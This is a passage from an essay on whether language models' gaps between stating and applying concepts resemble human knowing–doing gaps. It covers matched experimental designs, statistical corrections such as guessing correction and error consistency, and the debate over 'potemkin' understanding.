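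Motivation is harder to match because models have no use for money. Participants in the sentence study earned £0.30 for a task that took less than two minutes on average. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether merely mentioning pay affects models. It used a neutral prompt and four others, which differed in whether they offered pay for each correct answer and whether they included an instruction to simulate human behaviour. A study of gaps could offer half the people a real bonus and half the models a verbal one. If the bonus narrowed the human gap, lack of effort would explain part of that gap. If the verbal offer narrowed a model's gap, the safest conclusion would be that the gap depends on the prompt.

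Published tests such as the Force Concept Inventory are a problem because people or models may have seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a question online doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. It tested for memorisation by using GPT-4o to rewrite 100 exam questions in two ways. One version used entirely different wording, and the other described the main people or things in the question without naming them. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on these versions. But an indirect question may also be harder, so people should answer both versions too, and the experimenter should ask them whether they have seen the questions before.

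One version of an item is clearly not enough to test a model, because small changes can make a large difference. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a test of whether models can tell that someone has a false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the scenario put an object on a box instead of in it.

Answer format can hide what someone knows. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish a problem's difficulty from its task demands, which are challenges unrelated to the ability under test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem more difficult, while turning it into a story adds the demand of reading comprehension. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model had to either write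 the coat's price or just assign a higher probability to the right answer ($1.50) than to the tempting one ($3).

Hu and Frank tested 13 models on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding format for each. The more demanding format generally lowered scores, especially for smaller models, although this difference between smaller and larger models was not statistically significant for puzzles like the one about the coat. A gap between a multiple-choice statement task and a written application task could therefore come from the formats alone, so experimenters should use each format for both tasks. They should also have both people and models give actual answers, because they can't read probabilities from people's heads.

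Keeping the two tasks as similar as possible also helps. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models keep track of who knows what, first by requesting an action and then by asking a one-word question in the same scenarios. Models without extended reasoning correctly answered 95.0% of the questions about a teammate's knowledge, but only 61.5% of those about their own. So their trouble with their own knowledge was not simply a failure to act on it.

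Graders may favour one group without meaning to. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to people's because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative. A grader with the same preference might accept a model's fluent definition and reject a student's clumsy one that makes the same points. The conditional gap would then include the model's case but leave out the student's. Graders should not know who wrote an answer, and they should check it against a list of required points. Since a model's style may reveal its authorship, someone could first rewrite all the answers in the same plain style.

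*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers scrutinise the performance of machines much more than how they choose and score the people they compare them with. Better reporting would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

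### A hundred answers are not a hundred people

Suppose 100 students each answer the truck question once, a model answers it 100 times, and both get it right 60% of the time. The students' score is the share of a class that answers correctly, while the model's score is how often one program answers one prompt correctly. The closest human equivalent to the model's 100 answers would be one student answering 100 times and forgetting each attempt before the next.

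*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model as separate participants makes the sample seem larger and the results more precise than they are. Lin calls this pseudoreplication and recommends deciding what counts as a unit before the experiment. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much information such repetition wastes:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

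Here n is the average number of answers per item, and ρ measures how similar the answers to the same item are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Suppose a model answers 20 items 100 times each, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 99, or about 80, so the 2,000 answers give about as much information about the model's performance on items of this type as 25 independent answers would. Another 100 runs per item would add almost no information, but new items would help.

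Different kinds of repetition can therefore answer different questions:

| What the experimenter repeats | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| The same item with the same model | How often that model gets the item right with that prompt |
| New items with the same model | How well the model applies the principle in general |
| The same items with other models | How much models differ |
| New versions of the items with the same person | How stable that person's answers are |
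| The same items with other people | How much people differ |

Testing several models differs somewhat from testing several people. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models are not independent of one another. There are also few of them, and according to *GYROval*, comparisons based on 11 to 20 models can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the intended rate is 5%.

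Retesting the same people matters for this comparison, but researchers rarely do it. A gap of 40% in a class could mean that 40% of the students always fail or that every student fails 40% of the time. A model that fails an item on 40% of its runs resembles a student of the second kind. Without retesting people, we can't tell whether such students are typical or the model is unusually inconsistent.

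### Correcting for guesses

Comparing gaps from different item formats can also be misleading. Suppose 80 students correctly state a law, and 48 of them pass an application item with five options. Their conditional gap is 32/80, or 0.40. A model correctly states the law in 80 answers, and in 60 of these cases it also passes an application item with two options. Its gap is 20/80, or 0.25, so it seems better than the students at using the law.

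However, someone who guesses will get the five-option item wrong 80% of the time and the two-option item wrong only 50% of the time. Dividing each gap by the error rate of guessing gives:

students: 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50

model: 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50

The difference has disappeared. We would expect these figures if the students and the model could each apply the law half of the time and guessed otherwise. Forty students would know the answer and 8 of the other 40 would guess correctly, making 48. The model would know the answer 40 times and guess correctly 20 times, making 60. Mancoridis and colleagues also doubled their classification error rates to account for correct guesses.

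Students often don't guess at random, though. If all 32 students who failed believed that the heavier vehicle pushes harder, and nobody guessed, the correction would wrongly raise the gap from 0.40 to 0.50. A model may also prefer the first option, whatever it contains, so experimenters should shuffle the options.

The correction also increases the margin of error. With 80 answers, the 95% margin is about ±0.13 for the students and, if the model's answers are independent, about ±0.19 for the model. Giving both groups the same format avoids most of these problems. If that is impossible, a study should report the gaps both with and without the correction.

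### Do people and models fail the same items?

Two answerers with equal gaps may fail on completely different items. Error consistency measures how far they fail the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

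Two answerers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two answerers each get 60% of the items right, the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the items, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.50. If they agree on only 52%, κ is 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.50 is what we would expect if one answerer copied the other on half of the items and answered the rest independently.

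Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. In all three of their experiments with altered images, the networks were even more consistent with one another than people were in which images they got wrong. But the consistency between people and networks was close to zero in two of the three experiments. The researchers conclude that people and networks probably use very different strategies.

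A high κ would not have shown that the strategies were the same, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce identical results. A κ of zero does not always show that strategies differ either, since two people who use the same method and make only random slips will have unrelated errors. The κ between people and a model therefore needs to be compared with the κ between pairs of people and between repeated runs of the model.

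Kappa (κ) also depends on accuracy. If people get 60% of the items right and a model gets 90%, they can agree on at most 70% of the items. They would agree on 58% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.12/0.42, or 0.29, even if the model fails only items that people also fail. If either people or the model get everything right, κ is zero, and if both do, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, which makes κ easier to interpret for models of differing accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time still can't score above 0.20 on such items, so the items must be hard enough for the model too.

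A fair comparison also needs many items. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they reanalysed published comparisons of people and vision models, the general difference between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

Finally, κ doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If a student answers that the truck pushes harder and a model answers that neither vehicle pushes, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Researchers should also compare which wrong answers students and models give.

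### Gaps that come from unreliable items

The conditional gap includes only people who passed the statement task, and some of them passed by luck. Psychologists who study unconscious perception have a similar problem. They often select the trials on which people reported seeing nothing, then test whether the image still affected those people. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns that this can produce false evidence of unconscious influences through regression to the mean. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that if the reports are unreliable, some trials get the lowest rating only because of noise. On those trials, people saw more than their ratings suggest.

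Unreliable items can create a knowing–doing gap, as in a hypothetical class of 1,000 students where 600 know a law and can apply it, and 400 can do neither. The students who know the law pass any item 90% of the time, whether they have to state the law or apply it. The others pass 20% of the time.

| | Pass the statement item | Then fail the application item |
|---|---|---|
| 600 students who know the law | 540 | 54 |
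| 400 students who don't | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 620 | 118 |

The conditional gap is 118/620, or 19%, even though every student in this class who can state the law can also use it. Over half of the failures come from students who didn't know the law but guessed the statement item correctly.

In this class, 19% of the students who passed the first statement item would fail a second one, which is the same as the apparent gap between stating and applying. Researchers should therefore treat such a gap as real only if people fail application items more often than they fail another statement item of similar difficulty. Requiring students to pass both statement items would reduce the apparent gap from 19% to 12%.

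An experimenter can ask a model for the statement many times and see how often it is right. But counting only the runs with good statements and bad applications would repeat the mistake that Shanks describes. It is safer to use some runs to choose the concepts that the model can state reliably and separate runs to measure the gap.

### Why a double dissociation is stronger evidence

A dissociation is a difference between groups or conditions that appears on one task but not on another. Suppose people and a model both pass 95% of the statement items, but people pass 85% of the application items and the model passes only 60%. This dissociation could mean that the model has a special difficulty with applying principles, but it could also mean that the model is weaker overall and the statement items are too easy to show it.

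In a double dissociation, each side does better on a different task:

| | Statement items | Application items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 85% |
| Model | 95% | 60% |

The model and people must differ in at least two ways to produce these invented figures. A single general ability that helped with both tasks couldn't explain the figures, because the model would need more of it than people to explain the first column and less to explain the second.

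A flaw in the study could still produce a double dissociation. For example, graders who like fluent prose could raise the model's statement scores, and figures it can't read could lower its application scores. The conditions therefore still need to be matched. A double dissociation also doesn't prove that the two tasks draw on separate stores of knowledge, since they may make different demands on reading or memory.

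On most datasets in *The Generative AI Paradox*, at least one model beat people at writing answers but not at choosing them. This is close to a double dissociation, but different people provided the two human scores. Berry and Broadbent's experiments are a better example because the experimenters controlled what changed. Practice improved only people's control of a system, and instruction could improve only their answers about it. A study could similarly test whether training a model on explanations improves different tasks from training it on worked examples.

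### The closest existing study

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) comes close to a matched comparison. It tested language models on 52 physics concepts, such as gravity and buoyancy. In the easier tasks, models described a concept or recognised it from a definition with the name removed. In the harder tasks, they saw three pairs of coloured grids and chose which of four concepts explained the change within each pair. A block that falls to the bottom of a grid might illustrate gravity.

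GPT-4's descriptions contained no physics errors, but it answered only 41.3% of the grid questions in one set correctly when it received the grids as numbers. GPT-4o, which received pictures, got 52.3% on the same set and 45.2% on another. People got 92.0% and 89.5% on the two sets, and guessing would get 25%. If we treat GPT-4's descriptions as its statement task, its conditional gap on the first set is 58.7%, or 78% after correcting for guessing.

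There is no equivalent figure for people because nobody tested whether they could describe the concepts. The participants could also ask GPT-4o to define concepts they found unclear. Only three people answered each question, and a college education was generally enough to solve the questions, according to the paper. The human scores show that the grid questions were reasonable, but they don't show how often people who can state a principle fail to use it.

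The paper argues that unfamiliar grids can't explain the models' low scores, because GPT-4o correctly described the objects and changes in 86.7% of a sample of 60 grid pairs. But each question contains three pairs, so if errors were independent, GPT-4o would misread at least one pair in about 35% of questions. It might still choose the right concept from the other two, but misreading could explain a substantial part of its failures.

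Recognising gravity in a grid is also quite different from using a law of physics. A person could easily recognise it and still believe that a heavy truck pushes harder than a light car. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, the study's design would need only a few additions to compare people and models fairly, most importantly a statement task for people.

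### A protocol for a matched comparison

A full study could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the concepts.** Use at least 20, including some with well-known misconceptions, such as Newton's third law, and some without. Add a few invented concepts, with definitions that everyone studies beforehand, so that neither people nor models can have met them before.
2. **Write paired items.** Give each concept two statement items, one asking for the principle and one for an explanation of it, and at least four application items. Keep the scenarios and formats as similar as possible. Describe any figures in words, and have experts confirm the answers.
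3. **Make new variants.** Write several unpublished versions of each item. Test them on people first, and keep application items that they get right about half of the time.
4. **Vary the help.** Assign people and model runs at random to one of three conditions: no help, a hint that an earlier concept is relevant, or the principle printed above the question. As with the fortress story, the hint should not reveal the solution.
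5. **Recruit the groups.** Test students who have recently studied the concepts, adults who haven't, and experts. If 100 students pass a statement item, the margin of error on their gap will be at most about 10 percentage points. Retest some of each group with new variants a week later. Include models from several developers, with and without extended reasoning, and run each item at least 20 times.
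6. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Treat people and items as the units, and average repeated runs of a model before comparing it with people. Report the gap with and without the correction for guessing, the failure rate on the second statement item, κ within and between the groups, and the wrong answers they chose.

The study should also say in advance which results would support which hypothesis:

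| Hypothesis | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The gap is mostly noise | Those who pass one statement item fail the other as often as they fail application items |
| People who can state a principle rarely misuse it | Students who pass both statement items have a gap close to zero on new variants |
| Models have the same gap as people | The gaps are similar, people and models fail the same items in the same ways, and hints help both equally |
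| The gaps differ only in pattern | Models fail different items, but the same causes, such as missing a cue or following a wrong rule, explain the failures of both |
| The gaps differ in kind | Under matched conditions, models repeatedly fail in a way that no group of people does, and no cause known from people explains it |

The last row is the hardest to establish, because testing another group of people or giving a better hint could always change the result. Firestone gives an example of a difference that held up to such checks. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Human limitations couldn't explain why people did better, and the people and networks chose between the same two answers. That result concerned a particular type of network, and a difference between people and today's language models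 would likewise apply only to the models studied.

The second row concerns Mancoridis and colleagues' premise about people, which this protocol could test without any models. If 80 students passed both statement items for a concept and none failed an application item, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. If a quarter of them failed, and failed again on new variants a week later, the premise would not hold for that concept.

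## Do the gaps of models differ from human gaps in kind or only in pattern?

A matched comparison can show that people and models fail on different problems, but only an account of the causes can show whether their gaps differ in kind or only in pattern. The gaps differ only in pattern if one causal account explains both, allowing for differences in factors such as past experience or time to think, and they differ in kind if no single account does.

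Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates the distance d from the time t and the acceleration due to gravity g:

d = ½gt²

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the distances right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But LOOK-UP fails on any time that isn't in its table.

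A third program might use EQUATION's formula with g set to 8 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. Its distances would all be 18% shorter than EQUATION's, but changing one number would remove the difference, so these two programs differ only in pattern. LOOK-UP differs from both in kind, even though its score is close to EQUATION's, because no setting would turn its table into a formula.

The account has to be specific enough to make testable predictions about which problems a person or model will get wrong and what would help. "Experience shapes both" is true of people and models, but it doesn't predict who will fail which problem. But if the account had to describe every neuron and chip, any two systems would differ in kind.

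### The positions

Mancoridis and colleagues make the strongest claim for a difference in kind, since they define potemkins as misunderstandings that people cannot have. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) takes a similar view from philosophy, arguing that knowing-that and knowing-how are systematically disconnected in artificial agents, whereas people typically integrate them. An expert craftsman may be unable to explain her skill, while a model explains its answer fluently whether or not the explanation matches how it produced the answer. But Berry and Broadbent's experiments showed that the two can be disconnected in people too, so the claim that people typically integrate them needs a figure for how often they do. The paper's evidence also comes from only two domains.

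In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) also see a difference. In their view, people rely on compact mental models of causes, while language models rely on statistical correlations on a scale no person could match. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test of arguments, but its score fell to the level of guessing once researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer gave away the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that very large systems of correlations might still amount to a new form of understanding, better suited to problems that need a vast store of recorded knowledge. The field was divided in 2022, when 51% of 480 language researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

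How different models seem from people also depends on how well we think people do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animal minds against an exaggerated idea of typical human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to neural networks. A good example of the error is to assume that people who can define a concept never misuse it. But showing that this standard is too high doesn't tell us what the right one is, and people may still misuse concepts much less often than models do.

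Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a competence because it doesn't do the task as people do. They judge a method by how general it is. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competence at addition, because it would be useless for new sums. Their view allows for a difference in kind, since a model could apply Newton's laws well by a method no person uses.

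*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* offers the most direct evidence for a difference in pattern only. It had 142 people and 46 models choose between two endings for everyday stories. In one story, a bowl of soup is on a table and someone turns on the stove. The correct ending is that the soup gets colder. People and models often got this wrong, but both did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71%, and the types of problem that were hard for them were mostly hard for gemma-4-12b, a small Google model, too (r = 0.89). The researchers then disturbed neurons inside models and found that neurons responding to a story's specific content did more to make models answer like people than neurons responding to its abstract structure. The paper concludes that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

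The conclusion about people is less secure, because it rests on the similarity between their errors and the models' errors. That similarity is also weaker for higher-scoring models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90%, well above people, but gemma-4-12b, which scored 61%, matched people's answers more closely.

### Do stable beliefs explain the errors?

A student who believes that the stronger side exerts more force makes predictable mistakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single belief could predict a model's answers in the same way. In one of three domains, they described 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease. For each patient, a model answered 16 separate questions, such as how likely the disease was, whether to test for it and whether to accept a bet on it.

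Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. They then used z to predict the other answers. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula was

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and a and b are constants for each question. If b is positive, a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. If b is very large, the model switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" at some threshold.

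The predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The method predicts what a model will answer, not what is true, so it could detect a false belief as easily as a true one. But it measures beliefs about particular cases, and a model could have a steady belief about every patient and still misapply a principle it can state.

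Models' mistakes about principles can be stable too. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often misused concepts but rarely contradicted itself. Research on knowledge in pieces found that many students switch between ideas. So stability doesn't distinguish models from people, though the content of their errors sometimes does. On the frames-of-reference test, models and students tended to choose different wrong options.

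### Who repairs a contradiction?

GPT-4o wrote words that didn't rhyme and then, when asked, correctly said that they didn't. Recognising a mistake in reply to a question is easier than noticing it unprompted and fixing it. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested whether models could fix mistakes by having them repeatedly find counterexamples to definitions of concepts, such as accusing someone, and revise the definitions. The models did not seem to benefit, although philosophers have often improved concepts this way. Revision helps only if the critic finds real faults, and a model may be a poor critic. The paper acknowledges that a proper comparison would require people to play the same game.

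People can also be poor critics of themselves. Participants in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, and some justified them. Hestenes's graduate students corrected their misunderstanding of Newton's third law only after he asked the right questions.

People and models differ more clearly in how long a correction lasts. A student who sees why the truck and the car exert equal forces may still know it next week. A model loses a correction once the correction is no longer in its prompt, unless developers retrain the model or the system saves the correction and supplies it again. In this, a model resembles the amnesic patient H.M., except that practice improved his skills, while answering questions doesn't by itself change a model's weights.

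### Do hints and practice close the gap?

Hints can help models in ways that resemble how they help people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply numbers by 9/5 and add 32. Both did better when the prompt first said that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the instructions were already complete. Like the hint about the fortress story, the extra sentence may have helped the models use something they had already learned. McCoy and colleagues used numbers over 500 that were not multiples of ten to make memorised answers less likely, but couldn't rule them out.

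A sentence stating only that the task was to return an answer based on an input also helped. It contained no clue to the method, so better retrieval of the method is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Other gaps remained even when the prompt supplied everything the model needed. One task was to replace each letter of a sentence with the letter to its right on a keyboard. GPT-4 got no sentences entirely right at first, 1% when the prompt showed the keyboard, and 12% when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter. A patient person with that list would probably do much better. But as with the Tower of Hanoi, strict scoring of a long task hid partial success. One wrong letter made the whole sentence count as wrong, while the typical number of errors per sentence fell from 18 to 4.

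Practice can have larger effects. Further training greatly improved a small model's choices in the bandit games and made Alpaca-30B much more consistent. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than earlier models on many tasks and improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. These results don't suggest that models' gaps can't be fixed, although developers usually have to do the training.

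### When a likely answer beats the right one

McCoy and colleagues attribute many model failures to initial training in predicting the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better when the task is common and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task is purely mechanical.

A shift cipher is a good test because the solver only has to move each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words than when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy was 51% versus 13% on one cipher, and 97% versus 53% when it had to reverse a list of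 words.

A person who misapplied the cipher would be more likely to get a few letters wrong than to write a fluent sentence about the apocalypse. But people also let expectations override a rule. Habit causes mistakes when they have to name the colour of a printed word, and *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people overlook typos in predictable sentences. One account of all these cases is that a well-practised response competes with the one the rule requires. People's expectations come largely from experience and a model's from text, so this account predicts that the same cause will produce different errors in people and models.

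Reasoning training weakened the effect in o1 but did not remove it. The model was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, on more probable tasks and examples.

*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A model may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same trouble with names and addresses.

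### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the linguistic judgements implied by a model's probabilities with those it gives when asked. The implied judgements were often more accurate. In the languages with the most resources, this difference shrank from 22.8 to 3.8 percentage points as models got larger. In languages with few resources, it was small at every model size, but only because the implied judgements were close to chance. Models not yet trained to follow instructions also showed the difference, so that training can't be the only cause.

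This resembles the case of Chomsky's speakers, who follow a grammar they can't state. In both cases, the test may require something beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure. The difference was also smaller in larger models, which fits a change of settings better than a difference in kind.

A competing process can also prevent knowledge from being used. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. A network can develop a general method for such sums and still get new ones wrong because memorised answers interfere. Further training removes the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf also mention bilingual children who do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere.

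*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably argues on such grounds that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability. But when a model goes against its own correct reasoning as often as Gemma2 27B did in the bandit games, anyone who blames interference needs evidence of it.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The best candidate for a difference in kind may come from simple arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) searched four models for the parts that produce the answers. They replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem, then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

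Most of these neurons acted as partial rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons responded to different features of the problem, and together their small contributions made 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models used neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 are similar.

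Unlike a child's subtraction bug, a bag of heuristics has no single faulty procedure to find and correct. Its errors should depend on which partial rules apply to a sum, so they may look arbitrary to a teacher.

Even so, the comparison is not quite fair, because the models had to answer immediately after the equals sign, while the child wrote out her working. People who had to answer 226 − 68 at once might also combine an estimate with a guess about the last digit. diSessa describes physics knowledge as hundreds of small expectations, which is fairly similar to a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues identified the relevant parts of the models using sums that the models got right, so their evidence explains successes more directly than errors.

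For now, a difference in pattern seems the better description of most known gaps. Competition from practised responses, knowledge that a test fails to bring out, and reliance on many partial rules all have plausible human counterparts. But these accounts are still too loose to predict both a person's particular mistakes from their experience and a model's from its training data. There would be stronger evidence for a difference in kind if models that had written out a full method kept making errors from partial rules and people who had done the same did not.

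### Does the potemkin inference survive?

The argument that Mancoridis and colleagues make from definitions has three steps:

1. A person who can define a concept correctly will use it correctly.
2. A model defines the concept correctly and then misuses it.
3. The model therefore misunderstands the concept in a way that no person does.

Human gaps are evidence against the first step. Besides the physics students, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* cites a 2013 study by Lupyan in which people could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones, but were slower to recognise that a number like 798 is even and often called it odd. Many who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400. A model that gave such answers would look like a clear example of a potemkin.

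The third step doesn't follow without the first, but it may still be true. Evidence that people have more kinds of misunderstanding than Mancoridis and colleagues assumed doesn't show that models have the same ones. For example, the fact that students make other errors doesn't make GPT-3.5's circling rocket a typical student error.

A definition can also be useful evidence about people without being proof. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that asking someone to explain a principle is a quick way to judge how reliable she is when we have no record of her past performance. Such a test only has to be right most of the time. It may be much less informative for models, because the models in the potemkin study defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. Suppose they used the concepts correctly 70% of the time overall. Looking only at the concepts they had defined correctly could raise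 this to at most

0.70 / 0.942 = 74%

So a correct definition would hardly help us tell which concepts a model can use. It would help more with people if many of those who can't use a concept also can't define it. A correct definition could therefore be stronger evidence that a person can use a concept than that a model can, even though both have gaps, but this has to be measured.

Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that potemkins invalidate benchmarks taken from human tests, such as American high-school AP exams. Their results on definitions give limited support for this, because exams also ask students to solve problems. A model that can define a concept but misuses it may still do as well on other problems as on those in an exam. Their automated test is more relevant because it starts from exam questions that a model got right, although it counts chance errors as misunderstandings.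 They also accept that a model's exam score predicts its score on further questions of the same type.

In their summary for general readers, Mancoridis and colleagues make the more careful claim that models fail simpler tasks that any person with true conceptual understanding would handle easily. This claim doesn't depend on what people can define, so the physics students are not a counterexample. But it doesn't set models apart from people, because a student who has only memorised Newton's third law also fails the simple question about the truck.
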